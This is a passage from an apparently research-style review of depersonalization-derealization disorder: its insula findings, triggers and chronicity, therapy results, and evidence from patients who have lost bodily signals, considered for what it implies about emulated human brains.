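Many people with DPDR are also anxious or depressed, and both conditions can change how the brain responds to unpleasant pictures. Medford and colleagues required DPDR to be the main complaint, and most of their patients scored below the usual cut-off for depression. But the patients whose insula "re-awakened" differed from the others from the start. At the second scan, the five who improved averaged 3 on the Beck Depression Inventory, where higher scores mean worse depression, and the five who did not averaged 15. The unimproved patients were also more anxious, scoring 48 against 34 on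 the study's anxiety scale. The insula's response may therefore reflect the patients' mood as much as their depersonalization.

Changes in the insula are not specific to DPDR either. Murphy cites an analysis of more than 15,000 brain scans that found less grey matter in the anterior insula across six conditions, including depression, addiction and schizophrenia. A meta-analysis by Zheng and colleagues pooled five imaging studies of DPDR and found that the reported activations converged on the cingulate and medial frontal cortex, near the midline, but not on the insula. Five studies are too few to rule out the insula, and the method is better at detecting overactive regions than underactive ones.

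Depersonalization and mood can change separately, however. In the third case in the stimulation table, the patient's mood improved after seven sessions while the depersonalization remained. Jay and colleagues saw depersonalization fall sharply while depression scores barely changed. *Depersonalisation-derealisation as a transdiagnostic treatment target*, a 2025 review, found that in people with both conditions, treatment relieved depression more reliably than DPDR. That evidence was mostly single cases, but it suggests that emotional numbing in DPDR is more than a symptom of depression.

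It is unclear whether reduced activity in the insula causes numbness. The numbness might equally cause the reduced activity, because someone who feels no disgust at a picture has less disgust for the insula to register. Patients could also have learned to look at unpleasant things without engaging with them. People who have lost the insula on both sides to disease can still have emotions, which counts against the simplest version of the causal claim. Scanning patients before and after stimulation could help settle the question. Jay and colleagues did not repeat the scans, but they recommended combining treatment with brain imaging.

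If suppression comes first, an emulated person's feelings could fade even with an excellent simulated body. If the loss of feeling comes first and reduces insula activity, limited bodily signals become a more plausible starting point. The patient studies do not favour either order.

### What goes numb and what does not

Patients report that their feelings fade unevenly. *Emotional Disembodiment and Depersonalization Experiences*, a 2025 project at Vanderbilt University, first studied 121 people from the general population, who used a tool called emBODY to show where in their bodies they feel different emotions. People with high depersonalization scores had more trouble identifying and describing their emotions, a trait known as alexithymia. They also reported stronger bodily sensations for negative, high-arousal emotions such as fear and anger, whereas the inhibition model predicts weaker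 ones.

The second part compared 22 people with DPDR, 14 with schizophrenia and 22 healthy people. Those with DPDR had the most alexithymia and rated their ability to sense their bodies lowest. They had particular trouble trusting their bodies, listening to them and using them to calm down, but they could still tell one emotion from another. In interviews, they described knowing what they felt without feeling it in the body, and some said their emotions were stronger than usual in certain situations.

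Like the questionnaires on body awareness, these self-reports may partly restate the symptom, and people in the general population with high scores may not resemble patients. Still, the heightened emotions are hard to explain if the prefrontal cortex dampens all emotion. The suppression might fail when arousal is very high, or it might depend on the situation. Alternatively, the numbness may affect the sense that an emotion is one's own more than the emotion's strength.

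In depersonalization, outward expression and knowledge about emotion survive better than the feeling itself. Murphy notes that patients respond appropriately in interviews and that clinicians often underestimate how ill they are. She also reports that important memories and personal values can seem to belong to somebody else. Such patients still know what they valued.

### Whether a numbed person would choose as before

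There is little direct evidence on how DPDR affects choices or empathy. JM, the patient who lost track of his heartbeat, had altered empathy but had not complained of numbness. Saini and colleagues list decision-making and social ability among the things that depend on sensing the body, though the research they cite mostly concerns people without DPDR.

The most suggestive finding comes from healthy people playing the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. Many people turn down very unequal offers even though rejection costs them money. Tabibnia and colleagues (2008) found that when players accepted unfair offers, the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex was more active and the anterior insula was less active. Saini and colleagues cite the experiment as an example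 of the circuit at work in healthy people.

If people with DPDR have this pattern all the time, they might accept unfair treatment more readily than they used to. In the game, that would leave them better off. But an emulated person supervising an AI system would be there partly to object, and might let a problem pass if they noticed it without feeling uneasy. This inference is weak because it extends findings from a few minutes of play in healthy people to a lasting condition, and then to a brain that nobody has built.

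Knowledge could make up for much of the lost feeling. A parent with DPDR may feel no affection for a child and still collect them from school, because they know that they love the child. New situations are more likely to cause trouble than familiar duties, because there may be no rule to follow and because people often notice a problem by feeling uneasy before they can explain why. An emulated person would meet many new situations, and might also be easier to argue out of values that no longer felt like their own.

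Researchers could test much of this by giving people with DPDR the ultimatum game and unfamiliar moral dilemmas, then repeating the tests with those who recover. If patients accepted more unfair offers while numb than after recovery, the numbness would probably be changing their choices. A healthy comparison group would also have to take the tests twice, since people change how they play once they know the game.

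## What starts depersonalization and what makes it chronic

Most episodes of depersonalization end without treatment. By the usual prevalence estimates, only about one in 25 to one in 75 people who have had an episode have the disorder. The cause of a first episode may therefore differ from what makes depersonalization persist.

Danger is one reliable cause of depersonalization. *Understanding and treating depersonalisation disorder* (2005), a review based partly on experience at a London clinic, reports that healthy people in life-threatening danger almost always notice at least some of its features. In 1935 the psychiatrist Willy Mayer-Gross called depersonalization a "pre-formed response of the brain", a normal reaction to threat that becomes fixed in some people. If he was right, an emulated brain would inherit the reaction.

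### What patients think set it off

The most detailed list of triggers comes from Simeon, Knutelska and colleagues (2003), in *Feeling Unreal*. They interviewed 117 adults with depersonalization disorder in New York, most of whom had answered advertisements, and asked what had happened just before it began.

| Trigger | Number | Share of the 117 |
|---|---|---|
| None that the person could identify | 57 | 49% |
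| Severe stress | 29 | 25% |
| Cannabis | 15 | 13% |
| Panic attacks | 14 | 12% |
| Depression | 10 | 9% |
| Hallucinogens | 7 | 6% |
| Viral illness | 5 | 4% |
| Ecstasy | 2 | 2% |
| Ketamine | 1 | 1% |

The 60 people who could name a trigger named 83 in total, so some named more than one. The severe stress could be interpersonal, financial or work-related. The 57 who named no trigger include everyone whose symptoms began very early in childhood or went back as far as they could remember, and who could hardly have recalled a trigger.

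The other large series from that year, *Depersonalisation disorder* (Baker, Hunter and colleagues, 2003), described 204 people who had contacted a research clinic in London. According to Psychiatric News, 40 of them (about 20 percent) first felt depersonalized after taking illicit drugs and 28 (about 14 percent) after drinking alcohol. *Understanding and treating depersonalisation disorder* reports that 43 percent had a history of anxiety or panic attacks, though for some patients these had stopped long before they sought help for depersonalization.

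Medford, Baker and colleagues, in *Chronic depersonalization following illicit drug use*, studied 40 drug-related cases from a specialist clinic, probably the same 40 people. They made up 24 percent of a sample of 164, in which 12 percent blamed cannabis, 2.4 percent ecstasy, 1.2 percent LSD and 0.6 percent ketamine. The shares for cannabis and ketamine were nearly the same in London as in New York. The drug-related patients were younger and more often male than the others, but their symptoms were very similar.

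In New York, the five most common triggers did not significantly predict how severe the depersonalization was. The disorder seems much the same however it starts.

Panic attacks often trigger depersonalization but rarely lead to DPDR. *Co-occurrence of dissociation and anxiety and depressive disorders in adults* cites a study in which 49 of 61 patients with panic disorder had depersonalization or derealization during their attacks. For most people with panic disorder, the feeling presumably ends with the attack. When the New York patients with DPDR also had panic disorder or major depression, those conditions started significantly later than DPDR on average. Long-term depersonalization might contribute to both conditions, or all three might develop from the same vulnerability at different ages.

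### When the drug wears off and the feeling stays

Cannabis is a clear example of how depersonalization can outlast its trigger, because researchers know roughly how long the drug acts. Depersonalization from cannabis usually peaks about half an hour after a person takes it and fades within two hours. In a minority of people, it continues for months or years after they stop using the drug.

Simeon, Kozin and colleagues (2009), in *Is Depersonalization Disorder Initiated by Illicit Drug Use Any Different?*, surveyed 394 adults online. About half said drugs had started their symptoms, but this doesn't show how often drugs are responsible, because the survey appeared on the website of an organisation for drug-induced disorders.

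Of the 89 people who blamed cannabis alone, 59 said the symptoms began while they were intoxicated, and another 11 said they began more than a week later. Only six had never used cannabis before, and 25 had used it between 100 and 500 times, so inexperience was not the usual explanation. Fear often set the occasion apart, as 87 percent of the whole drug group remembered having a bad trip.

These are memories, sometimes from decades earlier, and someone with a lasting illness is likely to remember its first evening as terrible. But if the memories are roughly accurate, a drug that someone had taken a hundred times without harm started the disorder the one time it frightened them. Simeon and her co-workers had suggested in 2003 that a sudden, frightening change in how people perceive themselves might work like a traumatic event, and that a genetic or chemical vulnerability might explain why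 so few drug users are affected.

Most people who blamed cannabis for their depersonalization never used it again. Of the 26 who did, nine noticed no change and 17 got worse. The drug group and the rest of the sample scored similarly on the Cambridge scale, although the drug group had improved more over time.

### Childhood and age at onset

An earlier study by Simeon's group compared the childhoods of 49 patients and 26 healthy people. Mistreatment was more common among the patients, and emotional abuse in particular predicted how severe their depersonalization was.

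Emotional abuse does not seem to lead specifically to DPDR, however. Michal and colleagues compared their 223 DPDR patients in Mainz with 1,129 people who had depression without DPDR. The DPDR patients reported less childhood trauma and fewer current stresses, but more often had a family history of anxiety disorders. Only two of the 223 had post-traumatic stress disorder. Childhood abuse may raise the risk of many psychiatric conditions, and something else may determine which one develops.

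Anxiety is a possible cause. Michal and colleagues describe a study that followed people from childhood and found only one predictor of severe depersonalization at age 36: how anxious their teachers had rated them 20 years earlier. Parental death, divorce, poverty and accidents did not predict it. The teachers' ratings avoid the main weakness of the other evidence because the teachers did not know who would later become ill. Emotional abuse is not among the factors that failed to predict depersonalization, so this result does not contradict the New York one.

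The disorder usually starts in adolescence or early adulthood, though estimates of the average age differ by about seven years.

| Sample | People | Average age at onset | Average years since onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2003 | 117 | 15.9 | 15.8 |
| London, 2003 | 204 | 22.8 | More than 12 |
| Online survey, 2009 | 394 | 18.0 | 10.9 |
| Mainz, 2016 | 223 | 22.9 | 7.6 |

Only about 5 percent of the New York patients became ill after 25. Simeon and colleagues suggest that adolescence may be a vulnerable time because a stable sense of self is still forming. If so, an emulation of a settled middle-aged adult might be at lower risk than these averages suggest. But this apparent protection might depend on having a familiar body, which the emulated person would have lost.

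### Episodes that never end

Half of the New York patients said the disorder came on within hours or days. The rest described a gradual onset or could not remember a time before it. For 66 of the 117, the feeling had been continuous from the start, and another 13 had begun with episodes that merged into a constant state over months or years. About two thirds were therefore continuously depersonalized when they joined the study, close to the 69 percent in the online survey. The other 38 still had separate episodes.

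*Understanding and treating depersonalisation disorder* describes a different typical history, in which episodes become longer and more severe until they never stop. Saini and colleagues' simulated agent, which dissociated more readily the more often it had done so, fits that history well. It fits the New York patients badly, since more than half never had a period of separate episodes in which a habit could form. Either habit explains only some cases, or one long episode can form the habit as many short ones do.

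Time alone seems to help little. Of the 394 respondents to the online survey, 31 said they no longer had symptoms. Among the other 363, 54 rated themselves much or very much better than when the disorder began, and 75 much or very much worse. Severity was unrelated to how long someone had been ill, both in this survey and in the New York sample. But these samples exaggerate how permanent the disorder is, because people who recover have little reason to visit a specialist clinic or complete a survey about it. To find out how often a first episode becomes chronic, researchers would have to recruit people soon after it and follow them all.

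Symptoms often vary from day to day, even in people who always have them. In New York, 33 patients said stress made their symptoms worse, and 31 said unpleasant emotions did. Others said the same of tiredness, fluorescent lights, unfamiliar places or thinking about the symptoms. Relaxation, exercise, absorbing tasks and good company helped some patients. But 30 said nothing made their symptoms worse, and 46 said nothing made them better.

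### Mistaking a passing episode for madness

*Understanding and treating depersonalisation disorder* summarises an explanation that Elaine Hunter and colleagues proposed in 2003 for why depersonalization persists. They suggested that stress, low mood, anxiety or a drug can start an episode in almost anyone, and that whether it lasts depends on how the person interprets it.

Suppose two students have slept badly before an exam, and their own voices begin to sound distant. One puts it down to exhaustion, goes to bed and forgets about it. The other thinks, "My brain is not working." That thought is frightening, and anxiety can itself produce depersonalization, so the feeling gets stronger. The second student starts checking for it, perhaps by looking in the mirror to see if their face has changed, and notices every slight strangeness that they would normally have ignored. They stop seeing friends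 in case somebody notices, so they never find out that they could have coped, and they lose the company and activity that might have distracted them.

Some patients also get caught in circular questions such as "If I'm not really me, then who am I?" Clinical impressions reported in the review suggest that these questions make the condition worse by increasing the sense of unreality.

Hunter and colleagues' account resembles that of Ciaunica and colleagues, who also blame excessive attention to the self. But Ciaunica's group describes a fault in how the brain handles sensations, whereas Hunter's group holds that the sensations are ordinary at first and that the person's interpretation of them causes the harm.

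The best evidence comes from studies collected in *Depersonalisation-derealisation as a transdiagnostic treatment target*. Vannikov-Lugassi and colleagues followed 98 outpatients with depression, anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder and 49 other people. Those who ruminated more in one month had more depersonalization and derealization in the next, but depersonalization did not predict later rumination. Freeman and colleagues ran an experiment with 67 patients who had persecutory delusions, and depersonalization scores differed according to whether the researchers had increased worry, reduced it or left it alone. Neither study selected participants for having DPDR, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to people who have it. In another study, of 60 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, those who thought depersonalization was life-threatening were more likely to start avoiding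 situations soon after a panic attack.

In a randomized trial, the antidepressant fluoxetine did not relieve DPDR overall. Nine of the patients who took it also had an anxiety disorder, and depersonalization improved in all four whose anxiety improved but in only one of the five whose anxiety did not. This is a further hint that anxiety may help sustain depersonalization, but nine people are very few, and recovering from depersonalization could just as well have made them less anxious.

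Some observations fit the account poorly. If fear maintains the condition, more fear should make it worse, yet some of the New York patients said that intense fear or anger relieved it, as did exhilaration, exercise and pain. Simeon and colleagues thought that some patients were in a state of low arousal that stimulation could lift. For these patients, the inhibition model, in which emotion is numbed, seems a better explanation than escalating anxiety. Also, 13 of the 117 patients had never had a mood or anxiety disorder, though a person can be frightened by their symptoms without having one.

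Relaxation gives mixed results too. The New York patients named it more often than any other remedy, but a 1984 report found that tensing and relaxing each muscle in turn could increase depersonalization. Both findings make sense if the exercise calms people but also draws their attention to their bodies.

An emulated person would have unusually good reason to believe the frightening interpretation. If the second student thinks their brain isn't working, a doctor can reassure them that nothing has happened to it. An emulated person who felt unreal would know that engineers had just rebuilt their brain from a scan that might have been faulty. Engineers might also ask them every day whether they felt like themselves, which would encourage the self-monitoring that Hunter and colleagues blame. These are inferences from the cognitive account, and they would apply even if the simulated body worked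 perfectly.

### Whether therapy helps

Hunter's group based a form of cognitive behavioural therapy on the account. The therapist explains what depersonalization is and helps patients to question catastrophic interpretations, check themselves less and return to situations they avoid. The explanation alone may help. Many patients at the London clinic were relieved to learn that psychiatrists recognised their condition and that other people had it.

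*Depersonalisation-derealisation as a transdiagnostic treatment target* reviewed 76 papers, theses and conference reports on depersonalization in people with anxiety, depression or psychosis, published up to October 2023. It found no established treatment for depersonalization in any of the three groups. Most treatment reports described a single patient. As is normal for a scoping review, which maps the research on a topic, it did not score the quality of the studies. The table gives the main results for psychological treatment.

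| People treated | Treatment | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 patients at a depersonalization clinic, 2005 | Cognitive behavioural therapy for DPDR, 13 sessions on average | None | Depersonalization, anxiety and depression lower six months later |
| 36 patients at a depersonalization clinic, 2023 | The same kind of therapy, 18 sessions on average | None | Clinically significant improvement in all three |
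| 8 young outpatients with various diagnoses, 2021 | 8 weekly group sessions | None | 4 of the 7 who gave later ratings were below the clinical cut-off after six months |
| 21 adults with psychosis, 2023 | 6 weekly sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy | Usual care | Two thirds no longer met the criteria for DPDR, against one third with usual care |
| 69 psychosomatic inpatients, 2017 | 10 weeks of online self-help focused on emotions | Yes | Anxiety and depression fell, but depersonalization did not |

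The trial in psychosis is the most useful for judging therapy aimed at depersonalization, because it had a comparison group. A third of the patients who received only usual care also stopped meeting the criteria, so some of the improvement in the uncontrolled studies probably had nothing to do with therapy. The trial mainly tested whether a larger one was feasible, and 21 people are too few to show that the treatment works. A feasibility study of therapy for people whose main diagnosis is DPDR was under way in London when the review appeared.

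General psychotherapy has a worse record. The New York patients remembered 92 courses of it, of which two had definitely reduced their depersonalization and 21 had reduced it slightly. Most patients said therapy had helped them understand or cope with their symptoms but had not reduced them. Few had tried a therapy designed for depersonalization, and people whose therapy had succeeded would have been less likely to join the study.

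An effective therapy would not prove the cognitive account, because the therapist's attention and hope could also explain the improvement. The account does suggest a simple precaution for emulation. Engineers could tell people beforehand that they might feel unreal for a while, and that the feeling is common and usually passes. They could not honestly promise that it would pass if the simulated body were causing it, because the body would keep sending poor signals until somebody repaired it, whereas drugs wear off and exams end.

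### Bringing on the state in healthy people

Evidence that a simulated environment can make healthy people feel unreal would be more direct than patients' memories. Gatus and colleagues list many ways researchers produce the feeling: flashing lights with pulsing sound, staring at a dot on a wall or at one's own reflection, breathing too fast, taking drugs, and having very little to see or hear.

Drugs are the most controllable way to induce depersonalization, but the state they produce may not be the same as the chronic disorder. Ketamine produces effects like depersonalization in healthy volunteers, and lamotrigine reduces them, but lamotrigine did no better than a placebo in a trial of nine patients with DPDR. Such a small trial could have missed a benefit, but the result is a reason not to assume that a few hours of feeling unreal work the same way as years of it.

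Virtual reality is closer to what an emulated person would experience, because software produces what the user sees and hears. In 2010 Frederick Aardema and colleagues tested 30 healthy people before and after a session in a virtual environment. Afterwards the participants had more symptoms of depersonalization and derealization and felt less present in the real world. The increase was larger in people who already tended to dissociate or become easily absorbed. The study had no comparison group, so any absorbing activity of the same length might have had the same effect. A randomized trial published by Carina Peckmann and colleagues in 2022 also found that virtual reality induces such symptoms. Neither study shows that a healthy person can develop the lasting disorder this way.

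Virtual reality can also reduce depersonalization. In a 2022 study, 13 people with schizophrenia or a related disorder had up to five half-hour sessions in a relaxing virtual environment, and their depersonalization scores fell significantly after the first session. This study had no comparison group either. Still, whether surroundings are calm may matter more than whether they are real, which would fit the patients' reports that stress made their symptoms worse and relaxation helped.

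Gatus and colleagues favour virtual reality partly because it can safely simulate dangers such as a long fall. But they note that experimenters have rarely measured depersonalization and derealization separately. They knew of only one study that had done so while changing the viewpoint from which people saw themselves. If a headset mainly makes the outside world seem unreal, its effects are more relevant to an emulation's surroundings than to its simulated body.

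While a person wears a headset, their heart, lungs and gut keep sending signals as usual, so virtual reality tests an artificial world combined with a real body. An emulation with thin bodily signals might instead have a convincing world and a poorly simulated body.

### Removing the outside world

Sensory deprivation removes outside signals instead of replacing them. In the early 1950s, William Bexton, Woodburn Heron and Thomas Scott at McGill University paid 22 male students 20 dollars a day to lie on a bed in a small room. Translucent goggles let in light but no shapes, gloves and cardboard cuffs limited touch, and a foam pillow and the hum of machinery masked other sounds. The students could leave the bed to eat and use the toilet, but few lasted longer than two or three days.

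Many of the students found it hard to concentrate and began to see things that were not there. One felt that his mind was a ball of cotton wool floating above his body, and others felt as though they had two bodies. So a person can feel detached from the body while still receiving its internal signals. But the students were bored, isolated and mostly motionless for days, and any of these might have contributed. Their hallucinations also set their state apart from typical DPDR.

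Flotation tanks remove more stimulation for a shorter time. A person lies in a shallow pool of very salty water at skin temperature, usually in darkness and silence, and can get out at any time. In a 2024 study by Helena Hruby and colleagues, 50 healthy people spent an hour in a tank and, on another occasion, an hour lying on a bed. In the tank, their sense of where the body ended faded more and their sense of time was more distorted, yet they came out less anxious.

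Losing the boundaries of the body is therefore not distressing in itself. The floaters had chosen the experience, expected it to feel odd and knew when it would end, so they had little reason to take it as a sign of brain damage. The cognitive account would predict their lack of distress. Deane and colleagues' theory would too, because the floaters kept control over whether to continue.

Flotation is a poor model of thin bodily signals, though, because people notice the inside of their body more easily when there is little to see, hear or touch. Justin Feinstein and colleagues reported in 2018 that anxious people became calmer during a 90-minute float, and more aware of their heartbeat and breathing than while watching a nature film.

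None of these experiments reduced the signals from inside the body. An emulated person with a poor simulated body could have the opposite of the floaters' experience, with plenty to see and hear but no heartbeat to notice, and might not be able to leave after an hour as the floaters could.

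## What happens to people who lose bodily signals

Disease and injury can cut people off from signals inside their own bodies for years, which no ethical experiment could do. If reduced bodily signals were enough to cause depersonalization, these people should often feel unreal. Four conditions allow a rough test of this. In pure autonomic failure, the nerves that control the organs degenerate, so fright no longer makes the heart race. A spinal cord injury interrupts signals between the brain and the body below the injury. A brain infection occasionally destroys the insula on both sides. In locked-in syndrome, brainstem damage leaves a conscious person almost completely paralysed.

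None of these conditions silences the body entirely.

| Condition | What the person loses | What still reaches the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Pure autonomic failure | Automatic reactions such as sweating or a faster pulse under stress | Touch, breathing, muscle tension, most hormones |
| Complete spinal cord injury in the neck | Feeling and movement below the injury, and the brain's control of the sympathetic nerves | Vagus nerve signals from the heart, lungs and gut; hormones and other signals in the blood |
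| Damage to both insulas | The main cortical area for interoception | All the body's signals, through the brainstem and other parts of the cortex |
| Locked-in syndrome | Speech and nearly all voluntary movement | Hearing, vagus nerve signals, the blood, and often touch |

### Pure autonomic failure

In the 1880s William James and Carl Lange separately proposed that emotional feelings come from sensing the body's reactions, such as running away or a pounding heart. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, objects that the theory doesn't explain why some events make people run and others don't. *Breathing-driven prefrontal oscillations regulate maintenance of conditioned-fear evoked freezing independently of initiation* (2021) recounts a more direct objection from Walter Cannon. He removed the sympathetic nervous system from animals and found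 that their emotional behaviour did not diminish, though an animal's behaviour is poor evidence of what it feels.

Pure autonomic failure usually begins in middle age, and people who have it can describe what they feel. Their brains still send commands to the heart and sweat glands, but the organs barely respond, so a person can be terrified while their pulse stays steady. This is closest to the unresponsive kind of thin signal described earlier.

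*Neuroanatomical basis for first- and second-order representations of bodily states* (Critchley et al., 2001) compared brain scans of people with the condition and healthy people. Activity in the dorsal pons, a part of the brainstem that helps regulate the body, differed between the groups regardless of the task, while activity in the cingulate and medial parietal cortex differed only in some contexts. The researchers also linked the missing feedback to subtle impairments in patients' emotional responses.

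*Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback of autonomic responses* (Heims et al., 2004) tested how patients with autonomic failure make decisions and understand other people. One test was the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from four decks. Two decks pay more per card but lose money over time, and healthy players gradually learn to avoid them. Damage to the underside of the frontal lobes often impairs this learning and also blunts bodily responses, so some researchers had concluded that people need those responses to choose well. The patients played as well as healthy people. They also did as well at recognising emotional expressions, working out what others were thinking and judging social situations.

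The patients did worse on only one test, in which they had to attribute emotions. No single emotion accounted for the deficit, and Heims and colleagues caution that the result needs further validation. They suggest that this test may depend more on a person's own feelings than the other tests do. It is therefore the most relevant test to DPDR, because people with DPDR can also show good social judgement while feeling little. None of the tests measured whether the patients felt unreal.

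Heims and colleagues think that falling ill late in life may protect people, because they have already learned how to behave and their brains can still represent bodily reactions that no longer happen, through Damasio's "as if" mechanism. To test this, researchers would need to study people who never had normal bodily reactions or who lost them as children.

### Emotion after spinal cord injury

The best-known study of emotion after spinal cord injury was published in 1966 by George Hohmann, a psychologist who was himself paraplegic. He interviewed 25 men, who reported less fear, anger and sexual excitement than before their injuries. The change was greater in men with injuries higher up the cord, who had lost feeling in more of the body. One man still shouted when he saw an injustice, partly so that people would not take advantage of him, but said, "It's a mental kind of anger." These changes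 resemble emotional numbing in DPDR, but the men also said they had become more sentimental and cried more easily.

The men were comparing their current feelings with memories, and their lives had changed in many ways besides the loss of sensation. Kathleen Chwalisz, Ed Diener and Dennis Gallagher addressed part of this problem in 1988 by including a comparison group of people who used wheelchairs for other reasons. The people with spinal cord injuries still reported intense emotions, and many said some of their feelings had become stronger since the injury. In 1991 Bob Bermond and colleagues asked 37 people with cord injuries about their emotions before and after their injury. Most reported no loss of intensity, although they noticed fewer physical signs of emotion.

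More recent studies have found narrower differences. *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing* (Lucci, Sablone and Nista, 2016) describes a study in which a team led by Pistoia compared healthy people with people with complete spinal cord injuries. The injured people recognised emotional faces normally but had difficulty judging their own emotional reactions to frightening and angry scenes. *Cognitive and Emotional Empathy in Individuals with Spinal Cord Injury* (Guadagni and colleagues, 2019) found that people with cord injuries were more likely to work out what others felt by reasoning than by simulating the emotion. In the Vanderbilt interviews, people with DPDR similarly described knowing what they felt without feeling it in the body.

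These results could all be true if bodily signals make emotions stronger or more vivid but are not their only source. Similarly, *Applying Evolutionary Thinking to the Study of Emotion* (2013) describes people with facial paralysis who report normal emotions, and concludes that feedback from the face and organs may intensify feelings but does not seem necessary for them. However, people with facial paralysis still have a responsive heart and gut.

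*Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* (2025) cites research showing that the sympathetic nervous system tends to become overexcitable when cord injury cuts it off from the brain's control. Signals about some of the resulting changes, such as surges in blood pressure, can still reach the brain through nerves that bypass the cord. The brain may therefore lose some signals while receiving others that have little to do with what the person is feeling, which might be why studies of emotion after cord injury disagree.

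### Depersonalization after spinal cord injury

Lenggenhager, Pazzaglia and colleagues (2012), in *The Sense of the Body in Individuals with Spinal Cord Injury*, measured depersonalization directly by giving an Italian version of the Cambridge Depersonalization Scale to 30 patients at a hospital in Rome and 16 healthy people. Half of the patients were paraplegic, with spinal injuries at the level of the chest or lower back, and half were tetraplegic, with spinal injuries in the neck. They had been injured between 45 days and about 18 years earlier. The researchers asked about the past month instead of the usual six months, so that every answer would concern life after the injury.

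The patients scored 41.1 on average and the healthy people 22.8, a difference that was just significant (p = 0.05). Both averages are well below 70, the cut-off for DPDR, and the patients' average is less than a third of the 143 that Michal and colleagues found in people with the disorder. But a few patients may well have scored above 70, because the published margins of error imply a standard deviation of about 33 points among the patients, compared with 14 among the healthy people.

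When the researchers compared the groups item by item, three of the 28 items differed significantly:

- Parts of the body feel as if they do not belong to the person.
- The person has to touch themselves to make sure that they have a body or really exist.
- The person has lost some bodily sensations, such as hunger or thirst, so eating and drinking feel automatic.

With 28 comparisons, one or two would probably reach significance by chance, but the result for body parts was too strong to dismiss as a fluke. People with higher injuries also tended to endorse that item more (a correlation of 0.36). Each item is worth up to 10 points, so these three items could account for the whole gap of about 18 points between the groups.

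Someone with a cord injury may endorse these items for reasons unrelated to DPDR. A man who cannot feel his legs may reasonably say that they seem not to belong to him, and he has in fact lost some bodily sensations. The item about touching oneself is harder to explain this way because it concerns whether one exists. Lenggenhager and colleagues interpret it as a need for reassurance and describe patients who touched or pinched a leg to make sure it was there.

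Thirty patients are also too few to show whether cord injury causes the disorder itself. If DPDR affects 1 percent of the general population and cord injury tripled the rate, a group of 30 would contain fewer than one case on average. The study excluded anyone with a history of psychiatric illness, and those people may be the most likely to develop DPDR.

The researchers then tested the rubber hand illusion. The patients did not report a stronger sense of owning the rubber hand than healthy people did, although depersonalization often goes with a stronger illusion and people who cannot feel their own hands well might be expected to rely more on sight. In healthy people, the illusion also shifts the perceived position of their real hand towards the rubber one. The paraplegic patients showed no reliable shift, even though the injury had not affected their hands. Lenggenhager and colleagues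 suggest that the brain area for the hand had expanded after the legs stopped sending signals, which made the sense of the hand's position harder to override.

Sight can partly replace lost feeling. The neurologist Jonathan Cole described a paraplegic woman whose sense of touch on her skin was "amazingly vivid" but seemed to depend on seeing herself being touched.

### Life without the insula

*Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula* (Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues, 2012) describes a 57-year-old patient known as Roger. In 1980, a herpes infection of his brain destroyed about 90 percent of his insula and 99 percent of his anterior cingulate cortex, along with much of the medial prefrontal cortex and the areas needed to form new memories. The remaining insula tissue was mostly abnormal and showed no normal connections with the rest of the brain.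 His intelligence was in the normal range, and most people who met him did not notice anything wrong.

Nicholson's *Hearing Our Heartbeats* describes how researchers at the University of Iowa tested whether Roger could feel his heartbeat. They injected him and 11 healthy men with a synthetic form of adrenaline that raised their pulses by 25 beats per minute. Roger felt his heart as clearly as the others did, though slightly later. The researchers suspected that he was feeling it through his skin, from his chest wall and the blood vessels beneath the surface, so they numbed the skin there and repeated the injection. The healthy men still felt their hearts, but Roger no longer did.

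People therefore seem to have at least two ways of sensing a heartbeat. One depends on the insula and cingulate cortex, and the other runs from the skin to the somatosensory cortex, which maps the outside of the body. A simulated body without the heart's nerves might still give an emulated person some sense of a pulse if it modelled the skin and moved the chest with each beat.

Philippi and colleagues then tested Roger's self-awareness. An experimenter wiped his nose with a tissue and secretly put black eye shadow on it. When Roger later looked in a mirror, he wiped it off. He picked himself out of photographs with 100 percent accuracy, but recognised himself in only half of them when the researchers cropped them to show only his face. He felt more ticklish when somebody else tickled him than when he tickled himself. When the researchers interfered with his control of a box he was moving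 on a screen, he judged how much control he had as well as healthy people did.

The tickling result is relevant to Ciaunica and colleagues' theory that people with DPDR fail to turn down sensations from their own movements, since Roger evidently turned them down without a working insula. The recognition tests are less informative about depersonalization, because a person with DPDR can recognise their own face in a mirror even if they describe it as a stranger's.

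Roger's interview is more informative. Asked whether he could doubt his existence, he answered, "No… you should always realize you are alive and existing." He said he always had a sense of self when awake. These answers don't describe a feeling of unreality, but he was a poor judge of some of his deficits. He had lost his sense of smell but insisted it was fine, even after failing to smell a lemon while blindfolded. He also described himself as introverted, while his family found him outgoing. Philippi and colleagues suspect he still relied on an image of himself from before his illness. If so, some of his answers about selfhood may reflect how he used to feel.

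*Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula* (Damasio, Damasio and Tranel, 2013) describes another patient, whose insulas were both destroyed by the same kind of infection as Roger's, and reports that all aspects of feeling were intact. The paper proposes that basic feelings arise in the brainstem, which receives signals from the body through nerves and blood, and that the cortex mainly connects those feelings to decisions and imagination.

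*Preserved emotional awareness of pain* (Feinstein et al., 2015) reports that Roger still suffered from pain, sometimes excessively. The paper also reviews an older study in which six stroke patients with damage to one insula could feel pain without minding it, which is something like emotional numbing for a single sensation. But their damage often extended into neighbouring areas, and nobody has replicated the result. Other patients with insular damage became more sensitive to pain.

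These cases make it hard to argue that an underactive insula is enough to make a person feel numb and unreal. They are compatible with theories in which depersonalization requires a working insula. Seth and colleagues suggested that an intact insula might be needed to generate vague predictions about the body, and an emulated brain with a poor simulated body would still have its insula. Roger's case is closer to removing the part of the brain that receives the signals than to cutting off the signals.

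### Locked-in syndrome

Locked-in syndrome usually results from a stroke in the front part of the pons, which carries the brain's commands to the muscles. *Locked-in syndrome* (Hordila, García-Bravo and colleagues, 2024) describes people who cannot speak or move their limbs or face, but who remain conscious, can hear, and can usually blink and move their eyes up and down. Many communicate by choosing letters with these movements. Sensory pathways run further back in the pons, so touch often survives. Because the condition mainly removes the brain's control over the body, it is a weaker test of lost bodily input than the other conditions.

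Locked-in syndrome bears more strongly on theories that base the self on control, such as that of Deane and colleagues. If physical control mattered most, people with the syndrome should be miserable and among the most depersonalized people in the world.

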